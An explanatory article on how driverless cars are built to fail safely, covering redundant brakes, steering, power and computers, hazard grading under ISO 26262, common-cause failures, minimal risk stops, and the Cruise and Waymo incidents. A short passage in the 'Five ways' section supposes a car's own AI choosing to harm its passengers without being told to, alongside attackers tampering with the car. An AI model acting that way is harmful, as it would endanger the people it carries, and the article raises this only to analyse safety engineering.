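# Failsafe design in driverless cars, and whether a car's AI could turn against its passengers

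## What does it mean for a driverless car to fail safely?

A driverless car is a road vehicle that drives with nobody at the controls. Some carry paying passengers as robotaxis, some carry goods, and some are ordinary cars that can park themselves. The hardware and software that together do all the driving are called an automated driving system. Failsafe design prepares for failures in this system, and a failsafe is any provision that makes a failure end in a safe state. In a conventional car, the most important failsafe is the driver, who can brake, steer around trouble or pull over when a component fails, so a driverless car needs an onboard substitute for the driver.

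In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within the conditions its makers designed it for. One of the two legal instruments, under which countries recognise each other's approvals, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) will treat it as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

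### One moment of driving

Suppose a driverless car approaches a crosswalk at 50 kilometres an hour (about 14 metres a second), and a parked van hides part of the kerb.

Electronics360's *System redundancy in self-driving cars* (2021) describes the strengths and weaknesses of each type of sensor. Cameras are cheap and the best at classifying objects, but they need good visibility. Radar detects distant objects in any weather, but at low resolution. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives a sharp picture except in heavy rain or snow. Ultrasonic sensors judge distance well, but only close to the car. Perception software merges these readings into one description of the scene, including lanes, crosswalks, vehicles and cyclists. When the sensors disagree, some systems take a majority vote, and others give more weight to the sensor type that performs best in the current conditions.

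Prediction software then estimates what might move, and where. This is difficult where the van hides the kerb. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such a case mathematically. The van shrinks the set of positions and speeds that count as safe for the car, because somebody may be standing behind the van, but it does not change how the car responds to its brakes or steering.

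Planning software picks a path and a speed. A reactive planner continues as normal until a pedestrian appears, then switches to an emergency response. A proactive planner makes two plans in advance, one with a pedestrian and one without, and the car follows only the opening stretch they share, so that it can still stop. Finally, control software converts the plan into commands to the actuators, the devices that turn the wheels and press the brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

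The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) divided the driving task into operational functions, such as steering and braking, which work over milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as choosing a lane, which work over seconds. Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) dropped the timescales and placed perception among the tactical functions.

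Some cars use one large neural network, rather than separate software for each step, to turn sensor data more or less directly into driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a network must still contain the same abilities implicitly. Either way, a mistake early in the chain affects everything after it, so even brakes that work perfectly will carry out a bad plan.

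### Who is the backup?

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the standard source for the levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most for safety.

A Level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches, but a human is still driving it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on NewlyPossible.org, explains that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), leaves the driver responsible throughout. The car must check that the driver has hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. If not, it must warn the driver, and it must stop itself if the driver ignores the warnings. The driver is therefore the backup, but UNECE acknowledges that the better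 the system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. Monitoring equipment can detect physical signs of inattention but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation* describes a Level 4 system as one that handles all the driving within a limited setting and brings the car to a low-risk stop itself when it cannot continue. A Level 3 system also drives, but a human must be ready to take over when it raises an alert, for instance because a snowstorm has begun. Level 5 is Level 4 without the limits on where and when the car can drive itself. According to AUTOCRYPT, the main distinction in the new UN rules is also whether a feature needs a "fallback user".

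Many Level 4 cars have human backup from remote staff, who can advise a car when it meets something it cannot handle. Under the European Commission's rules, these staff may not drive the car. They can ask it to stop, or confirm a maneuver that the system proposes while the car is standing still, but the automated driving system continues to do the driving. Brettin and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a sufficiently reliable radio link to a moving vehicle, so even a car under remote control needs an automatic response if the link drops.

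### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

A fail-safe part is one that can switch off without danger. Electronics360 gives the example of power steering in a modern car, where an electric motor adds its force to the driver's. If the motor develops a fault, the electronics can cut it out, and the driver goes on steering with a heavier wheel. In a car with nobody in the driver's seat, switching off the same motor leaves nothing to turn the front wheels. Whether a part is fail-safe therefore depends on what surrounds it, including whether someone is there to steer.

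The obvious safeguard against a steering motor failing is to add a second one. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that engineers used the vocabulary of fault tolerance inconsistently. Their paper, *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, uses a two-motor system to define the terms. It gives each combination of faults a score: 1 if the system remains safe and still does its job, 0 if it remains safe but stops doing its job, and −1 if it is no longer safe. A system that scores 0 is fail-safe for those faults, and one that scores −1 is fail-unsafe. A system that scores 1 is fail-operational if it performs as well as before, and fail-degraded if it performs less well.

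To illustrate the distinction with invented numbers, suppose the car needs up to 10 units of torque, or turning force, at the steering rack, and motors A and B supply it together. Motor A then develops a fault and stops producing torque.

- If motor B alone can supply 10 units, the steering is fail-operational.
- If it can supply only 6, and 6 are enough to steer safely at lower speed, the steering is fail-degraded.
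- If 6 are too few to steer safely, the steering is fail-unsafe.

In every one of these cases motor A has done what a fail-safe part should do, by going limp instead of fighting its partner.

Stolte and colleagues reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep full performance after a fault. Several of the engineers they survey use it more broadly, for a system that keeps its core function at least long enough to reach a safe stop. The broader sense suits a driverless car better, because after a fault passengers need a car that can still steer and brake its way out of traffic, even if it can't finish the trip.

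All of these labels apply to particular faults, so a car may be fail-operational when one steering motor fails and fail-unsafe when both do. Stolte and colleagues note that to label a whole system, engineers would have to know every possible combination of faults, which they call "challenging to say the least". A system with just 20 distinct faults has more than a million combinations. Car engineers regularly assume instead that only one fault occurs at a time, and the protection duplicated hardware gives depends on that assumption.

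### Why a stopped car is not always a safe car

A Level 4 car can drive itself only within its operating domain (engineers say operational design domain), which is the set of roads, places, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. The domain can be very small. The European Commission limits self-parking systems to 30 kilometres an hour and to the parking areas their makers have specified. A car with no faults can also reach the edge of its domain, because fog has come down or roadworks have covered the lane markings, and it then cannot go on, just like a car with a fault.

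A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The driving that gets it there, such as slowing down and pulling onto the shoulder, is the minimal risk maneuver. The car as a whole has then failed safe, because it has abandoned the trip and come to rest. But it can do so only if its steering, its brakes and some of its sensing stay fail-operational until the wheels stop turning. This is the main reason a driverless car costs more to make safe than a car with a driver, who can provide part of that performance for free.

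Stopping does not always minimize the risk to passengers. A car standing in the fast lane of a motorway is stable and stopped, but its passengers are in serious danger from the traffic behind. Brettin and colleagues argue that a maneuver should not be called a minimal risk maneuver if it halts the car without any analysis of its surroundings. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions. The result does not apply to every emergency stop, since a car that can sense its surroundings may do much better than one that brakes blindly.

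Standards differ on whether a minimal risk condition is a safe state. Stolte and colleagues show that a draft of one international standard, ISO 21448, treated the two as the same, while ISO/TR 4804, a technical report from the same organisation, distinguishes them. The second view is more convincing, and it means that a car can reach its minimal risk condition and still pose more risk than anyone should accept. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* records an amendment by the UN's drafters that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

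Changing the phrase does not settle where the car should stop. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed requiring every automated system, with or without a fallback user, to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. A companion comment, SAE's *ADS* (2026), identified a gap in the April draft. Manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach its stopped condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, and the draft did not define "unsafe place".

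### Five ways a car can endanger its passengers

The failures described so far mostly involve broken parts, the first of five causes of danger. For example, a steering motor might burn out, a computer might crash, or a power supply might fail. The European Commission calls protection against such malfunctions "functional safety."

The second cause is misjudgment by a system whose parts are all working, as when the software misses a pedestrian or low sun blinds a camera. The European rules call protection against this "operational safety". They apply the same test to both kinds of safety, treating risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. Electronics360 recounts a fatal 2016 crash in which the camera system of a Tesla Model S, dazzled by the sun, failed to identify a light-coloured truck trailer across the road as an obstacle.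 The human driver was supposed to be the backup. A second steering motor would not have helped, because the steering did not cause the crash.

The third cause is an attacker, someone inside or outside the company who interferes with the car's software, sensors or communications. The car's parts may all work and its perception may be accurate, but the car is dangerous because the attacker wants something other than a safe trip.

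Fourth, the car may work as designed, but its designers may have given it the wrong goals, or goals that put other people ahead of its passengers. For example, it might give too much weight to punctuality and too little to caution, or it might be designed to spare pedestrians at its passengers' expense in an unavoidable crash.

The fifth cause is that the car's own AI chooses to harm the passengers. The system would have to represent the harm in some form and select it anyway, as an end or as a means to something else, without any designer or attacker having asked for it. A car that brakes violently for a shadow may injure its passengers, but this would not qualify because the system did not choose to injure them.

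Strictly speaking, only this last case is a car turning against its passengers. People use the phrase for all five, understandably, since someone locked in a car that is speeding towards a wall can't tell them apart. The difference matters to engineers because a second steering motor protects against the failure of the first, but not against harmful commands sent to both, whether they come from a hacker, a badly chosen goal or a hostile AI.

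## How do the brakes, steering, power and computers keep working after a fault?

A driverless car can keep steering and braking after a fault because its makers build in redundancy, meaning more than one way to do the same job. Engineers rank the possible failures by how much harm they could cause, then add backups for the most dangerous ones, such as brake failure, but not for harmless ones, such as a broken seat heater. Carmakers mostly use ISO 26262 for this, an international standard on hazards from malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles.

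### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

Engineers score each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E1 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C1 to C3, measures how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm. Together the scores give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements. Hazards below A are labeled QM, for "quality management", and need only ordinary good engineering.

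Only the worst score on all three scales gives a D, and each step down on any scale lowers the grade by one letter. Klomp, Jonasson and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in vehicle motion control for automated driving on public roads*, give these examples:

| Failure | Situation | Scores | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes do not work | City | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| Steering does not work | Highway | S3, E4, C3 | D |
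| Brakes come on suddenly | Highway | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| Brakes stay on at a constant level | Highway | S2, E4, C2 | B |
| Car does not accelerate | Highway | S1, E4, C1 | QM |

The two lower grades depend on a driver being able to coast to the shoulder when the car loses power. If nobody on board can respond, C3 is the natural score. Under the same rules, the grade for brakes that stay on would rise from B to C, and the grade for failing to accelerate on a highway would rise from QM to B.

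Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, give other reasons for calling ISO 26262 "not a perfect fit" for a Level 4 system. Such a car meets a huge variety of conditions, and engineers who analyse one item at a time may miss hazards that come from interactions. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, therefore draws on the standard without relying on it alone. Its competitor Zoox, owned by Amazon, follows the standard for the vehicle itself and combines the result with estimates of how often its software and remote staff will contribute to a collision (Zoox, 2026).

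For grade D hazards, the standard also sets a numerical target for random hardware failures, in which a part breaks or wears out at an unpredictable moment. Klomp and colleagues give the limit as 10 FIT ("failures in time", or failures per billion hours), which equals 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of driving.

Confirming such a figure by driving would take too long. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). If each drove for ten hours a day, the fleet would need almost seven years to cover 100 million hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components and the share of faults that the car's self-checks catch. They then cause faults on purpose to see what happens. Zoox does this in software, on test benches with real hardware,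 and in vehicles on closed courses.

### Brakes

In most cars with a driver, the brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the wheels. If the electronics fail, the driver can still stop the car by pressing harder. In a driverless car, an electronic controller has to create the pressure, so without a backup the car can't brake if that controller fails. Webb and colleagues explain that Waymo specified a second set of brake and steering actuators because systems without one failed too often for a car with no driver.

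Waymo (2020) describes a full secondary braking system that comes on immediately if the primary one fails. Either system can stop the car. The car runs thousands of checks every second for faults in its brakes, sensors and computers.

A car may need more distance to stop safely on its backup brakes. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so a backup that brakes half as hard needs twice the distance. From 50 kilometres an hour, a car braking at 10 metres per second squared stops in just under 10 metres, and one braking at 5 needs about 19. After a fault, the planning software therefore has to account for how hard the remaining brakes can slow the car, and leave a larger gap to the car in front.

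Zoox's robotaxi has no brake pedal, so the company asked US regulators for an exemption from part of the brake standard (Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*, 2026). Its earlier safety report (Zoox, 2021) describes two electronic control units, each able to manage the brakes alone. If both fail, a parking brake controlled by a separate system can stop the car.

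Tesla has gone further in removing mechanical parts. Its two-seat Cybercab is a Level 4 vehicle that typically has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*. It also has no brake fluid. An electric actuator at each wheel squeezes the brake disc directly, Collins (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab Isn't Just Missing a Steering Wheel*.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because a hydraulic system with no pedal would also need electricity, and if one of the four separate actuators fails, three still work. But the four are only as independent as their wiring, power supplies and controllers, which Collins does not describe. If one cable powered all four, a break in it would disable every brake.

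### Steering

An experiment by Klomp and colleagues shows how little time a backup has to take over. A test car was taking a curve with a radius of 50 metres at 70 kilometres an hour when its steering motor stopped producing torque. The front wheels of a moving car tend to straighten themselves, and within about 0.8 seconds the steering wheel had returned towards the centre and the car was leaving its lane. The test was harsh, with far more cornering force than passengers would find comfortable. But even in a gentler curve, the car cannot wait for a computer to restart, because it has to detect the fault and begin responding before the hazard develops.

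One way to keep the steering working after a fault is to use a motor with two sets of windings, the coils of wire that turn the shaft when current flows through them. Each set has its own power electronics, controller, power supply and data connection. Each controller compares the current and shaft position it measures with the ones it commanded. If one set of windings burns out, its controller cuts the current to it, and the other set keeps turning the shaft.

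Automotive IQ's *Towards highly redundant steering systems* describes a steering system from the supplier Bosch that keeps only about 50 percent of its electric assistance after a single failure. Such steering is fail-degraded if that is enough for a safe stop. Another supplier, Nexteer, also duplicates the torque and position sensors, because working motor windings are of little use if the controller has no data on the wheels' position.

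Two sets of windings in one motor share a shaft, so a seized bearing would stop both. Separate motors avoid this, though both may still push on the same steering rack. Waymo's 2020 design had a redundant motor system with independent controllers and power supplies, and either half could steer the car alone. Zoox avoids the shared rack by putting steering at both ends of its vehicle, so if one end fails, the other can still steer.

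A car can also steer with its brakes, because braking only the left wheels turns it left. This needs no steering motor, so it would still work if a shared design flaw disabled every motor of the same type. Klomp and colleagues describe a three-axle truck that completed a double lane change at 60 kilometres an hour using only its brakes.

Steering with the brakes has serious limits as a backup. The car cannot corner as hard as it can with normal steering, and how tight a curve it can take depends on the road's grip and the suspension's geometry. Long use overheats the brakes. The failed steering motor must also turn freely, or the brakes will have to work against its resistance.

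### Power

A steering motor with two sets of windings is useless if both lose power together. Traditional cars have a single low-voltage battery and one source to charge it, which is an alternator on the engine or, in an electric car, a converter that draws on the large battery. If that source fails, the low-voltage battery is the only supply left. Klomp and colleagues estimate that it can go flat within 20 minutes, depending on the load, and that automated driving needs more than 2 kilowatts continuously.

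Their proposed design has two low-voltage halves, each with its own battery and converter. Steering, brakes and computers take power from both. A link between the halves lets either converter charge both batteries if the other fails. But a short circuit in one half could also lower the voltage in the other through this link, so the car needs a switch that quickly separates them. Ordinary fuses are inadequate because some short circuits draw too little current to melt them. Electronic fuses can measure the current and cut it off. Even so, the engineers calculated that the design did not fully meet the target in 2019, because the converters failed too often.

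In the same paper, Klomp and colleagues examine the power board of a Tesla Model 3. The board could cope with one fault, but a further failure on top of a latent fault could shut down the whole board. A latent fault is one that nobody has noticed, such as a backup battery that went flat weeks ago. They judged the board sufficient for Level 2, where a driver can take over, and thought higher automation would need more. They assessed a car that Tesla sold to human drivers in 2019, and Tesla may have changed the design for its robotaxis. According to EVwire, the Cybercab has a different power supply, which runs at 48 volts.

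Waymo's 2020 report lists two independent power sources for each critical driving system. Zoox says its vehicle has two large batteries, one on each side beneath the passenger seats, which normally work as one. If one malfunctions, it disconnects itself and the other powers everything, with no loss of function, so the car can finish its trip. If both large batteries fail, or both of the converters that lower their voltage, two 12-volt packs supply enough energy for the car to pull over, flash its hazard lights and open its doors. Zoox was still describing a dual-battery design in June 2026, according to EVMagz.

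### Computers

A computer may stop responding, which is easy to detect, or produce wrong answers, which are harder to detect. Lockstep processors catch many wrong answers. Two processor cores run the same instructions, often a few clock cycles apart, and a small circuit compares their outputs. When the outputs differ, one core has made an error, but the comparison cannot show which, so the safest response is to shut down both. Lockstep therefore makes a computer fail-safe, but another computer has to take over to keep the car under control.

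That other computer can be a hot standby, which runs all the time and so needs no start-up. In Waymo's 2020 cars, the standby ran in the background. If it detected that the primary computer had failed, it brought the car to a safe stop and did not have to finish the trip.

Webb and colleagues describe how the car's response depended on the damage. If performance had merely degraded, the main software stayed in control and drove the car somewhere suitable, such as a side street where roadside assistance could reach it. In a severe and total failure, lower-level computers applied the brakes, which left less control over where the car stopped.

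Waymo's *A look under our trunk*, published in August 2026, describes a different arrangement, in which the computer is "designed like two independent engines". The two halves normally operate as one unit, and if one has a fault, the other takes over.

This design improves on a computer that can only stop the car. If one half fails, the other should be able to keep driving because it was already doing so. Constant use also exposes faults, whereas a standby can stay broken for weeks if its self-checks miss the problem.

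It is less clear how much performance the car loses. Waymo says that the two halves run "full parallel workloads". If that means each half does all the work, the working half can carry on as before. If the halves divide the work, the car loses half its computing capacity and may have to slow down or process its camera images less thoroughly. Waymo does not specify which it means, or whether a car with one failed half finishes its trip.

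The new computer also uses the vehicle's liquid cooling system. If both halves depend on one cooling loop, a leak could overheat them together. Waymo may well have prevented this, but it is worth checking, because a single event can also disable both engines on an aircraft. In 2009 an airliner leaving New York lost thrust in both engines after it flew into a flock of geese, and the pilots had to land on the Hudson River.

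Zoox uses two motion computers, the Executive Motion Unit and the Backup Motion Unit. Each has its own power system and can coordinate all the steering and speed control. They constantly monitor each other, but if each reports that the other is faulty, it can be hard to tell which is right. Zoox reduces this problem by using hardware that is very unlikely to fail undetected, so a faulty unit should usually detect its own fault.

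Tesla has published less about its backup hardware. *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) / Autopilot*, a compilation by an individual, lists the driving computer that Tesla introduced in 2019 as a redundant design with two chips, but this does not establish what one chip can do without the other. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a Model Y robotaxi with a hardware or connectivity problem flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place. It can do this only if its steering, brakes and computing still work after the fault.

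Tesla also counts remote operators as a backup. It told a US senator that they may take direct control "as a redundancy measure in rare cases", according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. A remote operator can help when the software can't handle a situation and everything else works, but not if the radio link fails or the steering stops responding to commands.

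Most of these designs aim to survive one fault. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Terechko and colleagues, 2022) presents a design meant to survive several at once. It spreads the work over multiple processors and networks, and moves through four modes as parts fail, giving up comfort or availability to preserve safety. The paper proves that a mathematical model of the design meets five safety requirements, even under combinations of faults that road tests would almost never produce. The proof holds for a real car only if the car's hardware behaves as the model assumes.

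### Data links and sensors

The computers send their commands over a shared network, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. A wire can break, a connector can work loose, or a faulty device can flood the network with messages. Receivers detect these problems when a message fails its error check or does not arrive on time. Waymo duplicated the critical control paths on separate buses so that the car can still pull over if one bus or connector fails.

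Waymo's car tracks its own motion with two inertial measurement systems, which sense acceleration and rotation. They check each other, and either can take over if the other fails. When they disagree, the car needs other evidence to determine which is right. If one indicates a sharp turn while the other and the wheel speeds indicate a straight line, the first is probably wrong.

The sensors that watch the road only partly overlap in what they can detect. Waymo's 2020 system combined three types of lidar with cameras and radar, and could detect objects up to 300 metres away. Radar can help when fog obscures the cameras' view, but no other sensor can detect the colour of a traffic light if the cameras fail.

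Cars can often compensate for weaker sensing by slowing down. Klomp and colleagues calculate that a car braking at 5 metres per second squared from highway speed needs about 90 metres of visible free road. By the same formula, ignoring reaction time, a car can stop within 90 metres from 108 kilometres an hour and within 45 metres from 76. A car that loses half its sensing range must therefore slow down by about 30 percent.

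If a sensor degrades, Zoox's vehicle can try to clean it, slow down, or stop. Because the vehicle drives equally well in both directions, it can also travel only in the direction where the faulty sensor matters least.

For almost two decades, developers agreed that a driverless car needed cameras, lidar and radar to cover one another's weaknesses, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Tesla instead relies mainly on cameras. Several cameras with overlapping views protect well against the failure of one, but less well against low sun or thick fog, which can affect all the cameras facing the same way. Tesla therefore restricts where and when the car drives. Its robotaxi operates in light and moderate rain, fog and snow, and should pull over if it meets unexpected extreme weather. That works if the car detects in time that its cameras' view is no longer good enough.

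### When one cause disables both channels

Engineers call each complete means of doing a job a channel. An example with invented numbers shows how much a second channel can help and what can reduce that benefit. Suppose a car has two steering channels, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. One channel alone would fail 1,000 times as often as the grade D target allows.

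If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour trip is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100 times lower than the target.

The car can reduce the risk of double failure further by stopping soon after the first fault. Either channel may fail first, so first faults occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the car stops within one minute, the chance that the surviving channel fails in that time is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the two gives a double-failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour. According to Klomp and colleagues, ISO 26262 similarly uses the probability of another fault to limit how long a car may drive on its remaining hardware.

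Now suppose that 2 percent of each channel's failures disable both channels at once, which is called common-cause failure. Water might get into a housing that holds both controllers, or both might contain chips from the same bad batch. Planning to stop quickly does not help in this case, because neither channel is left working to stop the car. The rate of losing both is then 0.02 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about 60,000 times the rate for independent failures when the car stops within a minute, and 20 times the grade D limit.

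A latent fault causes a similar problem. If the backup sits idle and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken 0.5 percent of the time on average. The main channel will then fail while the backup is broken at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, five times the limit.

For a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, these rates mean:

| Assumption | Both channels lost, per hour | Across the fleet |
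|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, one-hour trips | 10⁻¹⁰ | Once in about 700 years |
| Independent failures, stop within a minute | 3 × 10⁻¹² | Once in about 20,000 years |
| Idle backup, tested every 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Once in about 16 months |
| 2 percent of failures strike both | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | About three times a year |
| Grade D limit | 10⁻⁸ | Once in about 7 years |

A third identical channel would barely change the result if the common cause disabled that one too. Making every channel ten times more reliable would still leave the rate at twice the limit. To meet the target with the original parts, the designers would have to reduce the shared failures from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. Independence therefore matters more than the number of copies, so the channels need separate power supplies, wires that take different routes through the car, and computers in different places.

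ISO 26262 also allows designers to split a grade D requirement between two channels, but only if the channels are sufficiently independent. The split can be B and B, for example, or C and A. Each channel must be able to meet the requirement by itself, but its developers can follow the less strict process for its lower grade. This helps because a complicated driving computer may be very hard to develop to grade D. Designers can also split the requirement into D and QM, so that a simple, rigorously built safety monitor oversees a main system that is too complex to certify. Splitting the requirement does not relax the limit on random hardware failures for the pair as a whole.

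Two computers that run the same program and receive the same inputs will make the same mistake at the same moment, even if their boxes and wires are separate. For a programming error, the common-cause share is therefore close to 100 percent. Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way in 1996. Its two guidance units ran identical software, and a number too large for the program to handle shut down the backup. The active unit failed a fraction of a second later for the same reason.

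Engineers can guard against flaws in design and manufacture by using diverse channels, which do the same job in different ways. For example, a car can steer with its brakes, or use radar to back up a camera. Klomp and colleagues note that identical and diverse channels both protect against random failures, and that identical ones are simpler to build and maintain. Zoox applies diversity to software with a separate collision checker that has its own perception and algorithms. Waymo's 2020 cars also had independent collision avoidance systems.

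Diverse designs can also share the same flaw. If two teams write separate programs from the same mistaken specification, both programs will contain the mistake. Two neural networks with different designs may both fail to recognise an overturned truck if neither saw one in training. The second half of the 2026 Waymo computer may protect very well against a dead chip, but it protects against a bad driving decision only when it would have made a different one.

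## How does the car stop itself, and can a passenger make it stop?

Backup brakes, steering and computers give a damaged car time to carry out a minimal risk maneuver, but the maneuver can go wrong even when every backup works. The software may misread the reason for stopping or choose a bad place to stop, and once stopped, the car may need help to leave.

### From the trigger to the restart

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for starting the maneuver. Some are failures on board, such as a software error or a lost power supply. Others come from outside, such as flash ice, a landslide or a long break in the radio link. The car may also reach the edge of its operating domain, or a passenger may interfere with it. The hardest to handle are events the designers never considered, because nobody has written a check for them.

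Next the software must choose a place to stop. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the passenger safety plan filed with its California regulator, explains how. The software weighs the safety of riders and other road users, parking law, the rider's convenience and the effect on traffic. It uses a detailed map and what the sensors detect at that moment, such as a free stretch of kerb. Waymo's cars use the same method for ordinary drop-offs and for minimal risk conditions, so they use it constantly, although a drop-off rarely involves a broken sensor or only a few seconds' notice.

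Whether a faulty car should stop in its lane or drive to the shoulder depends on the risk of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car stopped in a motorway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute. If help takes 20 minutes to arrive, the total risk is about 2 percent. On the shoulder, the chance is 1 in 50,000 per minute, or 0.04 percent over the same wait. If getting there takes a minute of driving on backup brakes, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, the total risk is 0.05 percent, so driving to the shoulder is 40 times safer than stopping at once. But if the fault has disabled the car's sensors and a minute of driving carries a 5 percent chance of a crash, the car should stop in its lane, where the risk is lower.

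The choice therefore depends on what the car can still do. A car that has only met the edge of a fog bank keeps all its abilities and may drive to a side street or car park. Reaching the shoulder requires steering, brakes and a view of the traffic beside and behind the car. A car left with just its brakes can only slow to a stop along its present path. Brettin and colleagues point out that SAE International's taxonomy does not count such a stop as a minimal risk maneuver. The taxonomy gives stopping in lane as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", a separate category for when the proper fallback is unavailable.

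Standards cover how the car starts moving again in much less detail than how it stops. Under European rules, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. An ISO standard from 2024 always requires a human to take part. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed procedure in the regulations or the main safety standards. The rules also don't cover what to do about a partial failure, such as the loss of one of two power supplies. The car could still drive, but with no protection against the next fault, and a remote operator might have to decide whether it should drive to a garage or wait on the shoulder for a tow truck. Kröger and Brettin expect mistakes here, because the operator may have to make a difficult judgment within moments after hours of monotony, possibly while looking after several cars.

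### Switching plans and keeping a way out

Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive from proactive planning by whether the car knows which situation it is in when it has to act. They call each situation a mode. For example, "brakes normal" and "brakes degraded" are two modes, as are "the other car yields" and "the other car turns".

Reactive planning, which switches to a fallback once trouble appears, assumes that the mode is known. To guarantee safety, the fallback has to keep the car within a control-invariant set of positions and speeds. From any combination in the set, at least one available command keeps the car in the set, so the car always has a safe move.

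For a car approaching a stopped truck, the set contains every combination in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. From 50 kilometres an hour, that distance is about 10 metres with the main brakes and about 19 with the backup brakes, if they are half as strong. A reactive fallback therefore works only if the car has already left enough room for it. Suppose a car has braked late and is still doing 50 with 15 metres to go when its main brakes fail. The failure puts it outside the set, so it will hit the truck even if the backup takes over instantly.

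Proactive planning deals with modes that are still unsettled. Suppose a car is 40 metres from the middle of an intersection, again at 50 kilometres an hour, and an oncoming driver may turn across its path. If the car holds its speed and would brake at a comfortable 4 metres per second squared, it must commit to stopping or continuing after about 1.1 seconds. If it first slows to 36 kilometres an hour, braking at half that rate, it can wait about 2.4 seconds, which gives it about twice as long to see what the other driver does.

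However, the number of plans to prepare can grow quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce 1,024 combinations, and the car has a fraction of a second to plan for them. Zheng and colleagues find that engineers mostly handle internal faults reactively and increasingly use proactive methods for the behaviour of other road users. For scenes the designers did not anticipate, engineers rely mainly on testing, without mathematical guarantees.

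At some point the software has to treat an uncertain situation as settled. Zheng and colleagues give the example of treating another car's cut-in as certain once its estimated probability passes 0.95. A reactive response depends on the accuracy of that estimate. If the software settles on the wrong mode, the car will carry out the wrong fallback, even if it executes that fallback without error.

### Stops that did harm

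Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time, had a crash of this kind in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise told the US road-safety regulator in its recall notice that the collision software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of the lane after a crash of that type.

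Pulling over after a minor knock is sensible, since a car left in traffic may cause a second crash, but it is a terrible response when someone may be under the car. Staying put needlessly is a much less serious error, because the car will usually just block a lane. A proactive planner could therefore have kept the car still until it had ruled out that someone was underneath. After California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stationary in a similar crash.

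So many Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco during a power failure on 20 December 2025 that they blocked traffic. The failure cut off 130,000 customers at its peak, and videos showed cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo acknowledged that a spike in these requests created a backlog that added to the congestion, in a statement quoted in centro.co.il's *Here’s Why Waymo’s Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage* (2025). The outage also took down cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports.

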